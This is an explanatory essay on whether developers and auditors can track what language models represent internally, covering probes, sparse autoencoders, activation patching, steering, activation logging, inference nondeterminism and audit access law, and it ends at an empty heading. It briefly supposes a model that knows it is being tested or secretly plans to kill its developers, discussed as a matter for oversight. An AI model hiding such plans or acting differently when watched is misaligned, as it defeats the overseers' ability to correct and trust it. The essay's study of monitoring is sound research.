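# Whether developers can causally track the internal representations of AI systems

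## What is inside a running model and what tracking it would mean

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its developers choose the operations and the training procedure, but not what the numbers inside the network come to represent. In their research survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

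Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by the computations that produce it. Unlike brain scientists, they can record every number in a run, change any of them and run the model again. It is an open question whether this access lets developers, or outside overseers such as auditors and regulators, follow what a model represents as it works, such as that the sentence it is completing is about a spider or that its current conversation is a test. The question is partly technical. It is also partly philosophical, because it depends on what makes an internal state a representation of one thing rather than another, and on when a correct belief about such a state amounts to knowledge.

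### One prompt, step by step

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Completing it requires working out that the animal is a spider, which the text never states. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes it with "8".

Anthropic does not publish the dimensions of its models, so the sizes below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two models with publicly downloadable weights. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, is a transformer, the design behind most current language models.

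The program first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 entries. If each word makes one token, the sentence fills eleven positions. For each position, the program looks up the token's vector, a list of 2,880 numbers, in a table. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the model's running record at that position.

The residual stream then passes through 36 layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can take in something from "legs", "spins" and "webs". The second part is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on each position separately; researchers credit it with much of the retrieval of stored facts. Both parts read the vector and add their result to it. Barez and colleagues write the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ as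 follows, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ stands for the residual stream. Because each component only adds to the stream, the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. Researchers can therefore examine what a single component contributed to a run.

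After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table, the unembedding matrix, which turns the vector's 2,880 numbers into 201,088 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. To write a longer answer, it appends that token to the text and repeats the whole process.

This computation used two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the 116.8 billion numbers set by training, which make up the lookup table, the matrices inside attention and the MLPs, and the unembedding matrix. They are the same for every prompt and are stored in a file of about 61 gigabytes. Only about 5.1 billion of them act on any one token, because each layer has 128 alternative MLPs and selects four for each token. The activations are the numbers that the model computes from this particular sentence.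 The residual stream alone, counted after each layer, contains about 1.1 million of them (11 positions × 36 layers × 2,880 numbers). Changing the end of the sentence to "builds anthills is" would change the activations from the first changed word onwards, but none of the weights. Despite their name, "attention weights", which determine how much one position draws on another, are activations, because the model computes them afresh for each input.

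Weights and activations can both hold information, but of different sorts. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of its activations, the vectors that pass through it. On this distinction, the weights hold the general fact that spiders have eight legs, but only the activations can hold the information that the current sentence is about a spider.

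Anthropic researchers used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 they found "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component of the activations with the corresponding ant component and left the rest unchanged, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps made the expected new answer the top one in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The spider example is therefore one of the cleaner cases, and the method fails in many others.

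### Vehicle and content

Calling an activation a representation of a spider does more than report its values. Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle, which is the state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* illustrates the difference with a map, where the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

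A thermometer also has a vehicle, the height of its column, and a content, the temperature of the room. Someone could measure the column precisely, record its movements and raise or lower it at will, but they couldn't tell what temperature it represents without the scale. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees in a 20-degree room still represents the temperature as 30 degrees, but incorrectly.

A reading tracks what a model represents if it changes when the represented content changes and stays the same otherwise. It should match what the model represents even when the model is wrong. After the researchers replaced the model's representation of a spider with that of an ant, the prompt still described an animal that spins webs. A reading that still returned "spider" would have been right about the prompt but wrong about the model's state. So an overseer who wants to track a model needs a method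 that does more than infer from the input what a sensible system ought to represent.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers sometimes use the word "feature" for a part of the network, such as a neuron, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Separating these meanings gives two research questions with different methods: what a model has learned to represent, and which of its parts carry that content. Machine-learning papers also use "representation" loosely, for any pattern of activity between input and output. In the stricter sense that Williams and colleagues adopt, a representation has the function of encoding something and thereby guides what the system does. A pattern that correlates with spiders but that no later layer uses would not count as a representation of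 them.

Single neurons are poor candidates for the vehicles in a language model, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector with as many numbers as the activation. Multiplying the two number by number and adding up the results shows how far the activation points that way. A space of a few thousand dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so a model could represent far more contents than it has numbers in its residual stream. Barez and colleagues treat both ideas, that contents are represented as directions and that a model can hold more of them than it has dimensions, as hypotheses with good support in some settings and known counterexamples in others.

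The best-known direction is the one labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found halfway through the layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. The texts that activate it most strongly are nearly all references to the bridge. Pictures of the bridge activate it too, although the researchers had searched for directions using only text. Activity along the direction is the vehicle, and its content, if the label is right, is the bridge.

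The label is open to dispute, even among people looking at the same activation data. Weaker activity along the same direction also occurs for other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the paper, warns that naming a direction after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the direction is active. The direction can respond most strongly to the bridge and still be active mostly on unrelated text if strong activations are rare and weak ones common. A weak activation might then represent the bridge faintly, something broader such as famous landmarks, or something English has no word for.

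### Four tools

Researchers use several methods to connect vehicles with contents, and four come up repeatedly in the debate. Two of these observe a run without changing it, and the other two intervene in it.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many labelled texts (some about animals, some not, for instance), saves the activation $h$ at a chosen layer for each, and fits a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that the prediction $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ matches the labels, where $g$ turns raw scores into probabilities. Because a probe reads activations without changing them, high accuracy on new texts shows that the activation contains enough information to recover the property, but not that the model uses that information, as Barez and colleagues stress. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with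 the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. One safeguard is to train a second probe of the same kind on randomly assigned labels and compare the two. If the second does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

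$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, gives its strength in this activation. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the activation and its rewritten form. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for fewer active directions. (The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.) Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about one million, four million and 34 million directions. Fewer than 300 were active on an average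 token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, so up to 35 per cent may have gone undescribed. A sparse autoencoder is also an observational method, and its training objective does not include meaning. A person or another language model labels a direction afterwards by inspecting the texts that activate it and proposing a description.

Activation patching intervenes. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, lets the computation continue and measures the change in the output. With the legs example, one could take activations from a sentence about an animal that builds anthills and insert them into the run about webs. A suitable measure $M$ would be the score for "8" minus the score for "6". The effect of the patched component is then

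$$M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

A large value shows that the component affects this answer on this pair of inputs, but it doesn't show what information the activation carried. The two sentences differ in the animal and in every word that describes it, and the patch may have copied over an already computed "6". (The Anthropic researchers checked for this in their own swaps. Swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the number, as one would expect if the model determines the animal first.) A value near zero is also hard to interpret, because a second pathway in the model may do the same work as the altered one.

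Steering also intervenes, but it needs no second run. The researcher picks a vector $v$ and adds a multiple of it to the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens whatever lies along $v$, and a negative one weakens it. In *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration that was online for 24 hours, Anthropic strengthened the bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had not added an instruction to the prompt or trained the model further, so the change in activations caused the change in the replies. This is good evidence that the direction affects talk of the bridge. But such a strong intervention cannot by itself show whether the much weaker activity along that direction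 in ordinary conversations plays the same part.

### Three questions and four views

Arguments about access to AI systems often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whoever holds a model's weights and runs it can record any of its activations. At the longest input that gpt-oss-120b accepts, 131,072 tokens, the residual stream alone comes to about 13.6 billion numbers. Anyone with the hardware can inspect gpt-oss-120b, but an auditor of a Claude model depends on what Anthropic allows. Even for developers, recording every activation does not identify the ones that make up a given state. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a researcher may find a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, while other structures that also affect refusal may remain undiscovered.

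A complete record of the vehicles is not enough to determine the state's content, or what it represents, as the dispute over the bridge label shows. A one-word label may also be too little. "Spider" names a kind of animal, but it does not show whether the model represents that the animal in the sentence is a spider, or whether the model treats this as true, supposes it for the sake of argument or attributes it to a character in a story. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that interpretability should aim at such attitudes, including belief, desire and degrees of probability, each directed at a whole proposition.

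A developer may have a correct belief about a model's state but hold it for a bad reason. Williams and colleagues recount an example. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined the probes and found that they often relied on features that correlated with truth in the training examples but not reliably in other material. Someone using such a probe would still be right much of the time. Whether those correct beliefs count as knowledge depends on how much reliability, or what kind of causal link, knowledge requires, and theories of knowledge disagree about this.

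There are four views on these matters. The first is that developers already have the causal access they need, because they can record and change every number that the model's behaviour depends on. The second is that this access does not establish what the numbers mean, so developers still have to achieve thought logging, Chalmers's name for recording a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. The third is that interventions can show what a state represents, provided that changing the state changes the model's behaviour as a change in the supposed content should. The theory of causal abstraction makes this standard precise. The fourth is that oversight does not require a full account of what a model represents, and that partial readouts are enough if developers have tested how far to trust them.

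## The view that developers already have the causal access they need

A language model's behaviour depends only on numbers that its developer can read and change. So if the model represents a spider, a goal or the fact that someone is testing it, that representation is somewhere among those numbers. The argument that developers need no further causal access relies heavily on a comparison with brains, to which scientists have very little causal access.

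### Brains and networks

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists advantages that researchers studying artificial networks have over neuroscientists. A neuroscientist can record only some neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can test them with only so many stimuli. A researcher studying an artificial network can record every neuron while the network processes millions of images. The recordings have no noise, the neurons don't tire, and the researcher can return to the same unchanged neurons if the first recording missed something. Neuroscientists have also put great effort into mapping which neurons connect to which, but even a complete map would omit how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. In an artificial network, the weights give both, and the researcher can read them directly.

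The gap is just as wide for interventions. Optogenetics, which lets neuroscientists switch neurons on or off with light, was a major advance for their field. In an artificial network, setting a neuron to a chosen value is trivial. Olah mentions an experiment in which Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from generated pictures by switching off neurons in the network that drew them. In another, Hilton and colleagues blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy and left its other skills intact. Researchers can also work backwards from a neuron to its cause. They start with an image of random noise and adjust it step by step to make the neuron more active, so that whatever appears in the final picture is there because it activated the neuron. If the picture shows a whole dog's head, the neuron isn't just an ear detector. (The result also depends on the constraints that the researcher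 places on the image, and the method suits images better than text, since a pixel can change slightly and a token can't.)

Researchers can also study the same network, down to the individual neuron. Neuroscientists who study the same species still study different brains, and they soon lose the neurons they have recorded because animals die and electrodes have to come out. Olah and his collaborators could all look up unit 4c:447 in the image classifier InceptionV1 and agree that it detects cars. This may be the most valuable item on his list for oversight, because an auditor who has the weights could check a developer's claim on the same network the developer studied.

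Some of these advantages have shrunk since 2021. Olah pointed out that early vision in InceptionV1 involves only about 1,000 distinct neurons, because the network applies the same weights at every place in the image, whereas the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million. People could study all 1,000. Language models similarly reuse their weights at every token position, but gpt-oss-120b still has 116.8 billion of them, so having every weight on file no longer means that anyone has looked at each one.

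*The case for radical optimism about interpretability* describes a thought experiment in which AI systems are as hard to experiment on as brains. Researchers cannot copy, pause or rerun them, and can insert at most ten electrodes into each system, all much larger than the circuits they want to measure. Interpretability research would presumably make little progress. If so, the slow progress of neuroscience is only weak evidence that artificial networks are hard to understand, since neuroscientists have worked under similar conditions.

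Neuroscience provides some evidence on the other side. Demba Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that neuroscientists have become much better over the past decade at recording brain activity, at both larger and finer scales, but still lack a mechanistic theory that connects that activity with intelligent behaviour, so recording was evidently not their only problem. However, even the best brain recordings are far from complete, so we can't infer from this what complete ones would achieve.

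Complete recordings exist for neural networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that in this field "our observations are exactly precise and our experiments perfectly reproducible", and that researchers can intervene at any point as precisely as they like. They compare the researcher to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will.

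Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion from an older problem in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis added that this was not a real-life task, largely because nobody has that kind of information about a person. Chalmers thinks the task is more realistic for AI systems, because we can have "near-full knowledge of the algorithmic facts" about them, including what they would do under other conditions. He claims only that this knowledge gives interpreters a head start.

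The word "near" is there because no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so some facts about what a system would do may remain out of reach even for someone who has all its code. Chalmers also says that an interpreter needs relevant facts about the environment, along with the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. A developer can't learn those environmental facts by inspecting the machine, which matters if what a state represents depends partly on what usually caused it, during training or since.

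### Control without interpretation

The white-box argument is meant to show that people can use their access to every number without first making sense of each one. It first appeared in writing in Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI research. Belrose calls brains black boxes because brain scans such as EEG and fMRI pick up only coarse traces of neural activity, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Belrose calls neural networks white boxes because developers have "full read-write access to their internals" at almost no cost.

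Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes the fullest use of this access. The developer chooses a loss $L$, a number that is high when the model does badly on some task. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes, for every weight at once, how a small change in that weight would change the loss. The training program moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

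$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$ for the list of computed effects (the gradient) and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The program repeats this step until the loss stops falling. Nobody can do anything like this to a brain. A parent who wants to change a child's behaviour has to use example, reward and punishment, and may get the opposite of what they intended.

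Belrose concludes that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. If a model were secretly planning to kill its developers, the plan would be a pattern in the weights that gradient descent adjusts, and it would not improve the model's score. Training would therefore tend to remove the plan, even if no one had found it.

The argument is weakest in the step from "in the same numbers" to "would tend to remove it". The gradient measures only how each weight affects the loss, so a plan that doesn't change what the model does on the training examples gets no direct push. Belrose adds the premise that gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well and so discards useless extras. That may be right, but it is a claim about how training turns out, and full access to the weights doesn't establish it.

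Even if the premise holds, the argument supports the claim that developers can control a model's internal representations, but not that they can track them. Gradient descent produces new weights and a lower loss, but no list of the plans or beliefs that appeared and disappeared during training. To make such a list, developers would have to go back to recordings of the training run.

### What a log can hold

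Access during a run doesn't help someone investigating a week later unless someone kept a record. Developers can keep several kinds of record, which differ enormously in size.

The smallest log records each event around the model, such as the arrival of a request, a call to an outside tool or a reply that a filter blocked, with the time and the model version. It doesn't record what the model computed. A text log adds the prompt, the reply and any reasoning the model wrote out. In the example of the animal that spins webs, a text log would contain "webs" and "8" but not "spider", which the model represented only in its activations.

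Storing activations is expensive. Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, each of which occupies two bytes. For one token, the residual stream after every layer takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes,}$$

or about 1.3 megabytes. A million tokens take about 1.3 terabytes, and a service that processes a billion tokens a day would fill 1.3 petabytes a day. This leaves out everything computed inside the layers, including the attention weights, whose number can grow with the square of the length of the text. (Someone who has the residual stream and the model's weights can recompute those.)

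A developer can save space by storing only one layer, only the conversations that a filter has flagged, or only the output of a sparse autoencoder. Suppose that 300 of the 34 million directions in an autoencoder's dictionary are active on a token, the upper end of what Templeton and colleagues found. Each direction takes four bytes to identify and two to record its strength, so the token takes 1.8 kilobytes, compared with 16.4 for one full layer of the model above. But Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variation in the activations undescribed. If the state of interest was in that remainder, nobody could recover it from the log.

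The way to keep access to all of a model's activations with the least storage is to save the sequence of tokens and the settings of the run, then recompute the activations when someone asks for them. This works because the weights and the input determine the activations. At four bytes a token, a million tokens take about 4 megabytes, roughly 330,000 times less than the activations themselves.

| Contents of the log | Space for a million tokens | What an investigator can recover |
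|---|---|---|
| Events | Varies with the detail, usually small | What happened around the model, and when |
| Text | A few megabytes | What the model received and wrote |
| Tokens and settings | About 4 megabytes | The whole computation, after a rerun |
| Activations of one layer | About 16 gigabytes | One layer's states, as first computed |
| Activations of all 80 layers | About 1.3 terabytes | The residual stream after every layer, as first computed |

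The settings have to be complete, including the exact version of the weights, any hidden instructions at the start of the prompt, any steering vector in use, and the software and number format of the run. The log should also hold the tokens, because the same text can often break into tokens in more than one way. Developers have to keep old weights too, but these take up little storage space, at 61 gigabytes for a model like gpt-oss-120b. Rerunning the model takes less computing time than the original conversation did, because the program can process a finished text in parallel but had to write the original reply one token at a time. For most purposes, such a log looks like the obvious choice, as long as the rerun reproduces the original run.

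### Whether a run repeats exactly

A program running a network on a busy server can give different outputs for the same weights and input, even though the network, as a mathematical function, always gives the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test of this. They gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of tokens, to zero, so that the program always took the token with the highest score. All 1,000 answers should have been the same, but there were 80 different ones, and the most common occurred only 78 times.

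The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, where his birthplace began, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and further splits came later.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited count of significant digits, so the order in which a program adds them can change the sum:

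$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the left-hand sum, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a vastly larger number. Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, since a program that always added in the same order would always make the same errors. Many engineers blamed graphics chips, whose many cores work at once and may finish in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this was not the main cause. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times in a row, and an ordinary run of a language model typically includes no step whose result depends on which core finishes first.

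The order of addition depends on other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size varies with traffic. When a batch is too small to keep all the cores busy, the program may split a long sum into pieces, which changes the order of addition. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times. If two tokens are almost tied, as "Queens" and "New" presumably were in the eight odd cases, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text.

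The remedy is to keep the order of addition the same whatever the batch size. This means changing three operations: the matrix multiplications, a step that rescales the residual stream, and attention, which is the hardest to change. To process a text of 1,000 positions, the usual software might cut it into four pieces of 250 because four pieces are enough to occupy the chip. The altered version always cuts pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and a remainder of 232, however busy the server is. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

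This slows the model down. On a smaller model with a single graphics chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention, about 60 per cent longer than the standard. The company had not tried hard to make it faster. The remedy spread quickly to other software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the same month, announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. So anyone willing to accept the slower speed can repeat a run exactly on the same hardware and the same version of the software, but developers do not get this automatically.

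The problem is less serious for a log of tokens than the Feynman test might suggest. When an investigator reruns a recorded conversation, the program takes each token from the log, including the ones the model wrote, and computes the activations that go with it. A near tie at the 103rd token can't change the text, because the log already records which token was chosen. The activations will still differ slightly because of rounding, partly because the rerun processes the whole text at once, while the original server produced the reply token by token, and standard attention software adds up the numbers differently in the two cases. This difference would almost certainly not hide a strong signal, such as a clearly active "spider" direction, but it might move a probe's score from just above its threshold to below it. The risk is greater in models like gpt-oss-120b, where a tiny change in a routing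 score could alter which four of a layer's 128 MLPs process a token.

Small numerical differences can also add up to large effects. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another updates the weights based on how well the answers did. The two programs used the same weights but rounded differently. The model's performance collapsed partway through training when the researchers ignored this mismatch, but training went smoothly once they made the two programs produce identical numbers.

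Models that keep learning while people use them would pose a different threat to repetition. *AI is easy to control*, a second 2023 essay by Belrose and Quintin Pope, argues that researchers can reset a model's memory after each experiment, which makes the experiments perfectly reproducible and stops the model from adapting to them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that this is true of current language models but would not be true of a system whose weights change as it works, as he expects of future AI that learns more like a brain. Reading even one newspaper would make such a system slightly different from the one researchers had tested.

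Belrose replied in the comments that researchers can include the learning in the experiment by letting the system learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. Another commenter added that a detailed model of a person's mind would still have value after the person read a newspaper. Byrnes agreed about the newspaper, but thought the better comparison was how someone's values may change over years on the job.

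Belrose's answer works for testing what kind of thing the system will become. It doesn't help an investigator who needs to know what the system computed last Tuesday, because that requires the weights it had then. A full copy of gpt-oss-120b takes up as much space as its residual-stream activations for about 290,000 tokens. If a model learned from every conversation, the log would again need a lot of storage, unless the developer could store only the changes to the weights.

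### Who has this access

So far "the developer" has meant anyone who has the model's weights and the machines to run it. With a closed model, only one company has these. Everyone else sends text through an interface and gets text back, perhaps with the probabilities of a few tokens. These outsiders can't record activations. If the same question later gets a different answer, they can't tell why, since the company may have changed the model or the server may have been busier.

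*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need more access to AI systems. At the time, outside audits of the leading systems relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor can only send queries and look at the outputs. White-box access would also give auditors the model's weights, activations and gradients. They could then attack its safeguards more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly, and fine-tune it (train it further, which can bring out abilities it doesn't normally display). The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, code and the results of the company's own tests.

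The standard objection is that weights are worth a lot of money and that every additional holder makes a leak more likely. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need their own copy of the weights. The company could let them run their own analyses on its servers through a special interface, or have them work on its premises under contract. This seems right for most of the tools in the previous section, including probes. But the auditor has to trust that the model on the server is the one the public uses.

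European law covers logs and access to models in separate provisions. Article 12 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the logs must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. These are event logs in the sense above, and Article 12 does not require them to include activations, or the tokens and settings from which someone could recompute them.

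The duty also does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for others.

Article 92 lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models. The Office may do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it is complying with the law, or to investigate risks from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the kind of interface that customers use. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide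 annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026.

The phrase about further technical means looks broad enough to cover activations, though the article doesn't mention activations or weights by name and leaves the detailed arrangements to further rules from the Commission. To find out what a model was representing during a particular incident, the AI Office would need more than access to the model. It would also need the tokens of that conversation and the version of the weights that processed them, and an event log under Article 12 need not contain the tokens or preserve the weights.

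The newest offers of access are voluntary, so companies can withdraw them more easily than they could escape a legal duty. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company are much better placed than those with only a customer account, but they could be given any of the kinds of access that Casper and colleagues distinguish. How much these pledges help with tracking a model's states will depend on whether evaluators may record activations, rerun past conversations and publish what they find.

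### What the access reaches

An overseer with every permission and unlimited storage would still have to work out how to understand the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe how exact the researcher's observations are, but say that understanding remains elusive. They connect understanding with compression. Someone who has recorded the positions of an ideal pendulum for an hour can replace the record with an equation and a starting point, and learns how the pendulum works by doing so. But a shorter record doesn't always bring understanding. They give the example of a zip file, which is no easier to understand than the original. The log of tokens and settings is an extreme case. It reduces 1.3 terabytes to 4 megabytes and loses almost nothing, yet a person who reads it learns no more about the computation than they would from the text of the conversation.

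Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate the difficulty using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing a machine that processes information: the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations the machine uses to reach that goal, and the physical implementation. A neural network's implementation consists of matrix multiplications on particular hardware, and researchers know essentially everything about it. Representations belong to the level above, with the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose and then look for because no list of observations contained them.

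Estimates of how long that search might take are guesses. Byrnes accepts that developers can view every weight and activation, but thinks it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana". By contrast, the designers of an aeroplane that pitched to the left in thin air could probably explain why quickly, and the programmers of an operating system can often explain odd behaviour in minutes. In 2023, a commenter on his post called decades too pessimistic and expected a fairly rigorous set of tools in less than ten years.

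Anthropic could have copied, stored or overwritten Claude Sonnet 4.5's unspoken representation of a spider from the first time the model ran on the sentence, because the activations that carried it were already in the residual stream. Identifying those activations and connecting them with spiders took further work.

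## The view that access to activations leaves their meaning open

A developer who has recorded every activation in a run still has to work out what the model was representing. Philosophers have long studied a human version of this problem, and David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) is the best-known statement of it.

### From Karl to a neural network

Lewis's interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means from the physical facts about him, which Lewis labels P. P covers Karl's past and present, the light and sound that reach him, and which of these facts depend causally on which.

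Lewis called the task unreal only partly because of the missing information. He was asking how the physical facts settle what Karl thinks, not how anyone could find out, and he used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise that question. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs. The computational facts about an AI system may similarly settle what it represents, but developers could have those facts and still have no idea how to work out what it represents.

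To get from P to beliefs, the interpreter needs principles that connect beliefs and desires with evidence and behaviour. Lewis proposed six, all drawn from common-sense ideas about people. The principle of charity asks the interpreter to credit Karl with roughly the beliefs we would have reached with his evidence and training, including the mistakes. The rationalisation principle asks for beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to spell this out with decision theory, so that the act Karl performs has the highest expected utility of those open to him:

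$$EU(a) = \sum_o C(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $C(o \mid a)$ is how likely Karl thinks outcome $o$ is if he performs act $a$, and $U(o)$ is how much he wants that outcome.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine an agent's beliefs and desires, because a change in the supposed desires can offset a change in the supposed beliefs. Suppose a chess player moves her queen when she could have moved a rook. The choice makes sense if she wants to win and puts her chances of winning at 0.8 with the queen move and 0.6 with the rook move. It makes equal sense if she wants to lose and puts her chances of losing at 0.8 with the queen move and 0.6 with the rook move. A charitable interpreter would choose the first reading if anyone with her training could see that the queen move was strong.

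Lewis's other four principles concern language. Speakers generally try to say only what is true and expect the same of others. The meanings of their sentences follow from reasonably simple rules. A belief stays the same whether we express it in Karl's language or in ours. And what Karl is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a special reason to deceive or be secretive.

That exception matters greatly to overseers, who may want to look inside a model because they don't trust what it says. In Lewis's preferred method, the interpreter avoids this problem by working out the beliefs and desires first and treating speech as one more kind of behaviour to explain. This is harder with a language model because, as Chalmers notes, its main form of action is producing text. If the model also runs programs, the interpreter has more behaviour to use as evidence.

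Even an interpreter who did all this might not arrive at a single answer. Lewis accepted that when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. He did not accept that two conflicting interpretations of Karl's beliefs could both be perfect, and said that a proof that they could would only convince him that some principle was missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, however, concludes from W. V. Quine's arguments that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

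Chalmers's version of the problem replaces the physical facts with computational ones. Donald Davidson, to whom Lewis was replying, had limited the interpreter to behaviour, but Lewis and Chalmers both let the interpreter look inside. According to Chalmers, we still lack a complete theory of how states get their contents, though he thinks that partial theories, covering some systems or some attitudes, should be possible. With a complete theory and recordings of a model's activations, we ought to be able to work out the model's attitudes.

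### What a thought log would contain

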